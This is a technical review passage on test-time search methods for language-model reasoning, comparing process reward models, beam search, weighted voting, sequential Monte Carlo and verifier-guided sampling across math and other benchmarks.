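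In another test, the researchers added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%. The result is encouraging, but the test had only 100 questions, and the penalty was not designed for independent noise.

Running a beam search on the labelled questions at several budgets can reveal over-optimisation. If the verifier's scores for the final answers keep rising as the budget grows while accuracy stays flat or falls, the search is exploiting the verifier's errors. Counting how many surviving paths share the same early prefix is also useful, since a beam of closely related paths is most exposed to a shared error.

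### Judging a solution from its opening

Best-of-N only needs a verifier to judge finished solutions, while beam search also needs it to score early prefixes well. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the two approaches on 23 sets of math problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM made for that family of models.

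| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, compared with eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over eight samples | 71.4% | 1 |
| Best of eight by the last PRM score | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

The differences between best-of-eight, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant, so the extra computation brought no detectable improvement. At least one of the eight samples was right 79.8% of the time, so choosing better among them could have raised accuracy considerably. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree. It reached an answer only 53% of the time, probably because short prefixes contain fewer steps that could be wrong and so kept scoring higher than longer ones.

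Cinquin and colleagues attribute these results to the PRM's poor value estimates early in a solution. Near the end, the PRM's score correlated at about 0.5 with whether the answer was right. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was about 0.37.

Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect verifier, because the outcome is still uncertain early on. If half of all prefixes have a continuation value of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, a score that gives these values exactly has a correlation of only 0.4 with the final result. The average solution also had fewer than ten steps, so the earlier figure comes only from unusually long solutions, which may belong to harder problems. We therefore can't use the decline to measure how much worse the PRM itself gets.

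A more direct test compares the score with the continuation value. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, estimated this value by having six generators finish each prefix repeatedly, and compared it with the scores of the same PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used. The average gap between score and success rate, measured over groups of prefixes with similar scores, ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME. The scores were mostly too high, especially for weak generators and hard problems. A PRM has no information about which generator will continue the text, so it can't lower a prefix's score when the generator is too weak to finish it.

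Park and colleagues also report the accuracy of search with a budget of 64. The last two generators in the table are reasoning models, which often go back to correct themselves.

| Generator, on MATH500 | One sample | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
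| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

Beam search beat best-of-64 with all four ordinary generators, so Cinquin and colleagues' result doesn't always hold. With the reasoning models, best-of-64 was better by 12.2 and 3.6 points. On AIME with R1-Qwen-7B, beam search scored 13.3%, a single sample 14.1%, and best-of-64 26.7%. The PRM could still pick out good finished solutions from these models, but its scores on partial solutions guided the search poorly.

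### Solutions that correct themselves

One likely reason is that many PRMs learn to treat a mistake as final. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that PRM training usually stops at a solution's first wrong step, as Lightman and colleagues' did, and assumes that every later step is wrong too. Taking the minimum over the steps then makes the low score permanent. The repair probability in reasoning state propagation addresses this problem.

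In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. Verifiers that scored each step were particularly bad at recognising these answers as right. Step verifiers did worse with 7 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion, while outcome verifiers did better. Some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, though, in which case a low score for the reasoning would be fair.

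A verifier is more likely to reject a correct step somewhere in a longer solution. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, it will reject at least one step in about 18% of correct 10-step solutions and 64% of correct 50-step solutions.

One way to test how well a verifier judges partial solutions is to cut solutions to the labelled questions at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length, then finish each prefix several times. The test measures how often, given two prefixes for the same question, the verifier ranks higher the one that leads to correct answers more often. If it does little better than chance at a quarter, the generator should write further before the first selection. A second test checks how the verifier treats self-correction by comparing its scores for correct solutions that correct an earlier mistake with its scores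 for straightforward correct solutions to the same questions.

### Whether recalibration restores the ranking

When a verifier's scores are too high, the standard methods of adjusting them to match real success rates can't put a wrongly ranked pair in the right order. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, as temperature scaling does, best-of-N and beam search will choose exactly the same candidates as before. Other standard methods can turn different scores into ties, but they can't reverse the order of a pair.

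Park and colleagues' method could change the order, because it retrains the final layer of the PRM instead of adjusting the finished score. They labelled prefixes from 500 training questions with measured success rates and trained the PRM to give low, middle and high estimates of each rate. On AIME, the average gap for R1-Qwen-7B fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

The gap can be small even when the ranking is poor, though, as Taubenfeld and colleagues' thought experiment showed. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, the gap fell to 0.004, but this model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so giving every prefix the same very low score would make the gap about as small.

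In the best-of-N tests, Park and colleagues used the recalibrated scores only to decide how many solutions to sample, and ranked the solutions with the original PRM. The tests therefore show that recalibration is useful for setting the budget, but not whether it improves the ranking. With recalibrated scores, Llama-3.1-8B used 36% of the samples on MATH500 and reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% using all 64 samples. The original scores overestimated the chance of success so much that the program usually stopped after one sample, and accuracy was 46.7%.

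Some beam searches also use recalibrated scores to decide how many continuations to generate. With R1-Llama-8B, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% when the search did this, and it needed only 40% as many continuations. The gain could come from selecting less aggressively, without any improvement in ranking.

A user should make two checks on the same labelled prefixes. Comparing average scores with average success rates shows whether the scores are safe to use for setting budgets or deciding when to give up. Counting correctly ordered pairs within each question before and after recalibration shows whether recalibration improved the ranking.

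### A new subject

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where step labels are relatively easy to get. Lee, Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of verifier across 14 subjects, including law and health. Two judged the whole solution and two judged each step. In each pair, one produced a score directly and the other wrote out an analysis first.

In mathematics, where people had labeled the steps, judging steps beat judging outcomes when the verifiers produced scores directly, and writing an analysis helped, as expected. Across the 14 subjects, the two verifiers that scored directly were about equally good, and the step verifier that wrote an analysis was not competitive. The outcome verifier that wrote an analysis was the most robust, with gains in every subject. The pattern also held for solutions from other generators.

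The labelling of the training data explains part of this reversal. A 70-billion-parameter language model labelled the steps, and some of its labels must have been wrong. When Lee, Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted the human step labels in mathematics, the direct step verifier was very sensitive to the errors.

The written step verifier was trained only on analyses that agreed with the step labels up to the first error, which is harder to achieve for a long solution. This requirement removed many long examples and left about 94,000, compared with 172,000 for the written outcome verifier. The comparison is therefore good evidence against training on automatic step labels in this way, but weaker evidence against judging steps in general.

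The tests also used finished solutions to multiple-choice questions, and an outcome verifier that ranks those well may still be poor at ranking prefixes. A new subject can reduce performance more in a step-level search. In tests from November 2026 on subjects outside mathematics, beam search on step scores did worse than a single sample.

Cinquin and colleagues found that, even within mathematics, their PRM's scores correlated less strongly with correctness on problem sets it hadn't been trained on.

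An average over subjects can hide a failure in one of them, so the labelled sample should include a few dozen questions from each subject that matters. Comparing the verifier's choice with a majority vote over the same solutions in each subject will reveal a verifier that does much worse than the vote, though a difference of a few points means little with 40 questions.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

A verifier can also do poorly in a familiar subject if it rarely encounters the kind of mistake being made. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four large language models use a reference solution and a marking scheme to mark 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers to the same problems by language models. The table shows how often the four models' marks differed from an expert's by at least two points.

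| Judge | Answers by language models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' answers. A second person also marked 50 of these answers, and each mark was less than two points from the first, so an unclear marking scheme can't explain the judges' errors. The judges date from late 2025 and early 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

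Mao and colleagues then measured how predictable the faulty reasoning was to another model, Qwen3-8B. Before each step, they took the model's next-token probabilities and recorded the highest one given to any token that appeared in the step. The highest value in each faulty passage averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for language models. These are single-token probabilities, and the likelihood of a whole step would be far smaller, but the students' steps were also less predictable when measured by perplexity.

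Mao and colleagues suggest that the judges fail because the students' reasoning is unfamiliar to them. The two differences fit this explanation, but they didn't report whether the judges did worse on the less predictable student answers. Some errors also came from how strictly the judges graded. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro found the student's algebra mistake but still gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. A judge that overscores every candidate by the same amount could still rank them correctly.

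A search ranks text written by a language model, so its verifier would seldom have to score a student's mistakes. But the input to a verifier trained on one generator's solutions can change in a similar way when someone uses it to score another generator's. This may be why an ordinary PRM did so badly with a Llama model in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

One way to check for this is to collect wrong solutions from every generator the search might use, and from people if the verifier will also mark their work. Testers can then pair each one with a correct solution to the same question from the same source, and compare how often the verifier ranks the correct one higher. If few natural mistakes are available, someone who knows the subject can add realistic errors to correct solutions. This also shows which kinds of error the verifier misses.

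## Using likelihood and verifier together

Probability theory gives a natural way to combine likelihood with a verifier's score. If V is the true probability that a trajectory is correct, then

P(trajectory | question) × V = P(trajectory, and it is correct | question)

Dividing by the generator's overall chance of being correct, which is the same for every trajectory, gives P(trajectory | question, correct). We would get this distribution by running the generator many times and keeping only the correct solutions.

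### Sampling from the product

A program could compute this product for each candidate and keep the highest, but this has the same problems as ranking by likelihood. In the earlier table of invented trajectories, the correct solution had a log-likelihood of −30 and the short wrong one −18. If a verifier scores them 0.95 and 0.05, the product is still about 8,600 times higher for the wrong one. Ranking by V alone finds the single trajectory most likely to be correct, because V is that probability.

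The likelihood is in the formula because it determines how often each trajectory should appear. Sampling from the generator accounts for this automatically, so the program doesn't have to calculate likelihoods. It keeps each trajectory the generator writes with probability V, and the kept trajectories are distributed exactly in proportion to the product of likelihood and V.

Suppose the generator gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and a verifier scores right solutions 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. A plain vote picks the wrong answer. Among the kept trajectories, the right answer has a weight of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the wrong answer has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the right answer makes up 70% of them.

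Fadeeva and colleagues raise V to a power α, which sets the verifier's influence. At α = 0 the verifier has no effect, and α = 1 gives the product above. A high α also magnifies the verifier's errors. If log V is never off by more than δ, these errors change the probability of any outcome by at most tanh(αδ / 2). For δ = 0.2, this limit is 10 percentage points at α = 1 and 76 points at α = 10.

### The rule for the next step

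Keeping or rejecting whole trajectories wastes a lot of work, and choosing well at each step can take far fewer attempts. If a trajectory has 20 steps and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of being good, a program that samples whole trajectories needs about a million attempts to get a correct one, while a program with exact continuation values needs about two attempts per step.

To find the right probability for a next step s, we add up the product over every trajectory that begins with the prefix and s. The factors that come from the prefix are the same for every candidate, so they drop out. Three factors remain:

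P(s | prefix, correct) ∝ P(s | prefix) × V(s | prefix)^α × Q(prefix + s)

V(s | prefix) is the probability that step s is correct if the earlier steps are. Q is V^α for the rest of the solution, averaged over the continuations that the generator would write.

Nobody can calculate Q exactly, so Fadeeva and colleagues replace it with a trained estimate of continuation value. This counts the newest step twice, because a prefix that ends in a mistake already has a low continuation value. If only the correctness of the final answer matters, the exact rule is generator probability times continuation value, as in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

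The table applies both rules to the four first steps from the shirt problem, with α = 1 and invented generator probabilities.

| First step | Generator | Step correctness | Continuation value | All three factors | Without step correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 31% | 0.99 | 0.35 | 45% | 38% |
| "A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price drops to 60." | 15% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 55% | 48% |
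| "The price first drops by 25 dollars, to 55." | 9% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 6% |
| "A 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out." | 45% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 8% |

Both rules raise the useful calculation from 15% to about 50%. The three-factor rule almost never picks a wrong step, even one that the generator might later correct.

### Mixed scores in beam search

Researchers combined the two scores in beam search before anyone applied this derivation to it. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, had a model write several next steps and then answer a multiple-choice question about whether each was correct. With C as the probability of the option for "correct", the logarithm of their score is

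Σ over steps [λ log P(step) + (1 − λ) log C(step)]

At λ = 0.5, this score ranks candidates exactly as the product of P and C does, so a beam that keeps the highest-scoring candidates has the problem described above. Likelihood also counts twice, because the generator already proposes likely steps more often.

The weight λ is hard to interpret because the two terms differ so much in size. Suppose two steps differ by 10 nats in log-probability, and the less likely one has a correctness score of 0.9 while the other has 0.1. The logs of the correctness scores differ by only 2.2 nats, so the less likely step ranks higher only if λ is below 0.18. Xie and colleagues can also draw the surviving candidates at random, favoring those with better scores and reducing the randomness at each step.

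With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, a search that returned one solution raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 72.0% to 80.2%. A vote over ordinary samples reached 80.4% with about a quarter as many tokens. Combining many searched solutions gave 85.5%, but used 550,000 tokens per problem, compared with 7,400 for the vote. A version that needed less computation, run with Llama-2 13B, beat voting with a similar amount of computation (46.1% to 41.8%), but fell behind ordinary prompting on commonsense questions.

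Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid the mismatch in size. Their score is

λ × probe score + (1 − λ) × exp(mean log-probability of the step)

where a probe on the generator's internal activations estimates whether the step is correct. Both terms lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over five benchmarks, this beat self-consistency by 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 points with three sizes of Llama-2, and by 0.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Choosing steps at random instead did much worse, which shows that the combined score was useful, but not whether the likelihood term contributed anything.

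### Weighted votes and particles

Verifier-weighted voting is the simplest method that follows the derivation. The generator writes N trajectories, and each one votes for its answer with weight V. An answer's total estimates the sum of P × V over all trajectories that lead to it. Sampling already accounts for P, because the generator writes likely trajectories more often, so the program shouldn't multiply by likelihood again. Multiplying again would estimate the sum of P² × V, which favours likely trajectories in the same way as the power distribution with an exponent of 2.

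Weighted voting can't help if all N trajectories are wrong. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies to language models, uses the scores during writing. In the version that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. The generator adds one step to each of N prefixes, called particles.
2. The program weights each prefix by its estimated continuation value after the step, divided by the value before it.
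3. It draws N prefixes at random in proportion to these weights. Good prefixes may appear several times, and bad ones tend to disappear.
4. When a trajectory is finished, its last weight is the verifier's final score divided by the previous estimate. The program then takes a weighted vote.

If the shirt problem starts at a continuation value of 0.35, a step that raises it to 0.90 gets a weight of 2.6, and one that lowers it to 0.05 gets 0.14. Multiplying the weights along one trajectory cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves only the final score divided by the starting value. Errors in the intermediate estimates therefore don't bias the result when there are enough particles, but with 25 particles they can still eliminate every good prefix.

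Drawing after each step also causes delays, because steps differ in length and short ones have to wait for long ones. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* suggests drawing after a fixed number of tokens instead.

### Going back

Small errors can add up over a long text even when the program samples. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example where texts are strings of the letters a, b and c, and any text without a c is correct. Suppose a verifier overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%. A step-by-step sampler then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 a's, while an exact sampler would write 5,000, give or take about 50. Every text is still correct, so the errors here only reduce variety, but a similar build-up could favour a wrong line of reasoning.

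In another example, the verifier's score always arrives one step late, so it can't help choose the current step. It can still show that the previous step was bad, and a sampler that can delete steps can then remove it.

The remedy in the paper is a random walk among prefixes that sometimes adds a step and sometimes deletes the last one. The following weights produce such a walk:

- adding step s: P(s | prefix) × score(prefix + s)
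- deleting the last step: score(prefix)

The program picks each move with a probability proportional to its weight. If the verifier scored a prefix 0.50 but its possible continuations score only 0.05 on average, the walk goes back 10 times out of 11.

Multiplying all the weights at each prefix by P(prefix) gives the link between a prefix and its extension the same weight in both directions, P(prefix + s) × score(prefix + s). In the long run, a walk with symmetric weights visits each text, finished or not, in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, so it appears in proportion to its likelihood times its final score. The scores of unfinished prefixes affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions, but not the proportions themselves.

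The final score still has to be accurate, because the walk reproduces any error in it. The walk is also slow. With accurate scores, it goes back about half the time, so reaching a depth of 20 steps takes roughly 400 moves. The experiments covered balanced brackets, test cases for Python programs and some artificial tasks, so they provide little evidence about mathematical reasoning.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends the idea to images and robot plans, where the program goes back by adding noise. The paper's results kept improving with more computation after forward-only methods had levelled off. The guarantee requires the forward and backward moves to match, and a mismatch can bias the result even with a perfect verifier.

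### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

The method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose combines the three-factor rule with voting:

1. The generator writes one candidate for the next step.
2. A PRM estimates step correctness V, and a second model estimates continuation value Q. The candidate's weight is w = (V × Q)^α.
3. The program accepts the candidate with probability w. Otherwise, the generator writes another, up to five in total.
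4. If the program rejects all five, it picks one of them at random in proportion to w / (1 − w).
5. These steps repeat until the trajectory is finished.
6. The program produces five trajectories independently and takes a plain majority vote.

The formula in step 4 corrects for the earlier rejections. Rejected candidates appear in proportion to P × (1 − w), so multiplying by w / (1 − w) gives P × w again.

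Accepted candidates follow the intended distribution exactly, assuming the scores are right. But a high α makes acceptance rare. A good step with V × Q = 0.76 has a 76% chance of acceptance at α = 1 and only 6% at α = 10. In practice, the program rejected all five candidates in 46% of steps at α = 1 and 67% at α = 10, so at α = 10 the method is mostly a weighted random choice among five candidates.

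In the main test, the generator was Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, and the verifiers came from a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on competition mathematics. The benchmarks were MATH500, OlympiadBench (harder competition problems), ScienceQA, CommonsenseQA and Knights and Knaves (100 logic puzzles about liars). One baseline follows the generator's most probable unexplored branches, rather than sampling, to get 25 different trajectories, then takes a weighted vote. Compute is measured in trillions of operations per question.

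| Method | MATH500 | Olympiad | Science | Common sense | Logic | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 2 |
| Vote, 5 samples | 75.2 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 9 |
| Vote, 25 samples | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 5 samples | 78.0 | 38.6 | 61.5 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 52 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 253 |
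| Weighted vote, 25 likely branches | 78.6 | 43.8 | 67.5 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 249 |
| Beam, step scores | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 339 |
| Beam, continuation value | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 211 |
| Beam, step scores, then vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 340 |
| Beam, continuation value, then vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 60.7 | 217 |
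| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 78.7 | 42.4 | 65.2 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 288 |
| New method, α = 1 | 80.1 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 195 |
| New method, α = 5 | 81.2 | 44.4 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 265 |
| New method, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 290 |
| New method, α = 20 | 80.6 | 45.4 | 69.6 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 308 |

Beam search on step scores did worse on average than a single sample, while using about 160 times as much computation. It gained 6.8 points on MATH500, which resembles the PRM's training data, but lost 11.2 on ScienceQA. In one failure, on a competition problem about a sequence, the search kept calculating more terms in steps that each scored 1.000, though none of them advanced the proof.

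Much of the drop in accuracy came from picking the highest-scoring trajectory at the end. The same search followed by a vote scored 62.1% on ScienceQA instead of 44.8%, so the surviving trajectories often contained the right answer even when the highest-scoring one was wrong.

The new method beat the best baseline by 2.4 points. This slightly overstates its advantage, because Fadeeva and colleagues tried four values of α on the test questions. At α = 1, the value in the derivation, the method only matched weighted voting over 25 samples, though it used less computation. The best α is also uncertain. In a separate test on 100 questions per benchmark, values of about 3 to 5 worked best.

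How the search used the scores mattered more than which scores it used. With step correctness alone and α = 10, the new method averaged 61.8%, compared with 57.0% for beam search with a vote on the same scores. Continuation value alone gave 62.4%, and both together gave 63.1%. The new method also kept more variety. At α = 5, at least one of its five trajectories was right on 52 of 100 OlympiadBench problems, compared with 43 for beam search on step scores and 46 for plain sampling.

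In one test, the researchers added random noise to the verifiers' scores on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy generally fell for every method that used a verifier. The new method stayed fairly stable, especially on ScienceQA, where beam search lost more accuracy. Raising the search budget also hurt beam search on step scores, which began to get worse on ScienceQA once it kept three prefixes.

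Sampling can't correct for a verifier that scores wrong reasoning above right reasoning. One ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page between "parrot" and "property". The PRM gave higher scores to solutions that treated this as a question about meaning. A plain vote gave the right answer, while both the weighted vote and the new method got it wrong.

The gains also varied by model. With Llama 3.2 3B, the new method averaged 63.3%, against 61.1% for the best baseline, but used more than twice the computation. With Gemma 3 4B, it scored 70.4%, practically the same as weighted voting at 70.2%. The compute figures assume that the two verifiers share most of their calculations, but they didn't in the actual program. Without sharing, the figure for the best Qwen setting would be about 470 instead of 290.

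The new method scored 56.2% when its verifier was a probe on the generator's hidden states, compared with 55.5% for a plain vote over 25 samples, and it used somewhat less compute. On CommonsenseQA, though, the plain vote did better than every version of the new method.

### Letting an exact check decide

Some exact checks, such as running a program against a large set of tests, take a lot of compute. A search can then use a score that takes little compute to choose which candidates to check first. Formal proof search already works this way, ordering attempts by likelihood and checking them with Lean.

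Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a check is worth its price. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, c the cost of checking one, and h the chance that a candidate with a given score passes. The best policy checks a candidate only if h is above a threshold τ, which solves

c × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × g

The expected cost of finding a correct candidate is then c / τ.

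Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. A fifth of the candidates have a 20% chance of passing, and the rest have a 1% chance. The threshold is 0.133, so the policy checks only the better group and uses 75 units on average to find one that passes. Checking every candidate would take about 229.

In practice, nobody knows h for a new question, so Dughmi and colleagues' program starts by generating a few candidates and checking those with the highest scores. It then increases both the number it generates and the number it checks until a candidate passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, the expected computation is at most 154 times the best possible. Some such assumption is necessary because a correct candidate could otherwise have any score.

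In tests on 27 competition mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, the method came much closer to the ideal budget than its guarantee suggests. With each check counted as ten samples, it used about three times as much on mathematics, and four times as much on programming, as budgets chosen with hindsight. It solved every problem, while the best fixed budget of the same average size succeeded 74.4% of the time on mathematics and 88.0% on programming. But the researchers had removed all problems without a correct sample, on which the method would never stop. On the mathematics problems, the check compared answers with the published ones, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have.

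On the mathematics problems, many wrong solutions had higher PRM scores than the first correct one, so the program needed 46 checks on average, even with budgets set in hindsight. It needed about nine on the programming problems.

If the exact check takes less compute than the verifier, it should run first. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the generator write each step as an operation with its inputs, result and units. A program recalculates the result, checks the units, and deletes steps that fail. A PRM then scores only the remaining steps.

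The program can't detect whether a step uses the right formula or quantity, so the PRM has to assess that. Zi and colleagues trained it on pairs of steps in which both pass the program's check but one is wrong, for example because it uses the final velocity instead of the initial one.

At a beam width of 8, the filter reduced the PRM's computation by 28%. Accuracy on competition problems was 82.6%, compared with 81.0% for a search guided by an ordinary PRM. Using the saved computation for a wider beam raised accuracy to 83.8%. The two searches also used differently trained PRMs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone. In a separate best-of-8 test that used the filtered search's PRM throughout, adding the filter raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 51.5%. The filter saves less computation in subjects such as geometry, where fewer steps are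 calculations that a program can repeat.
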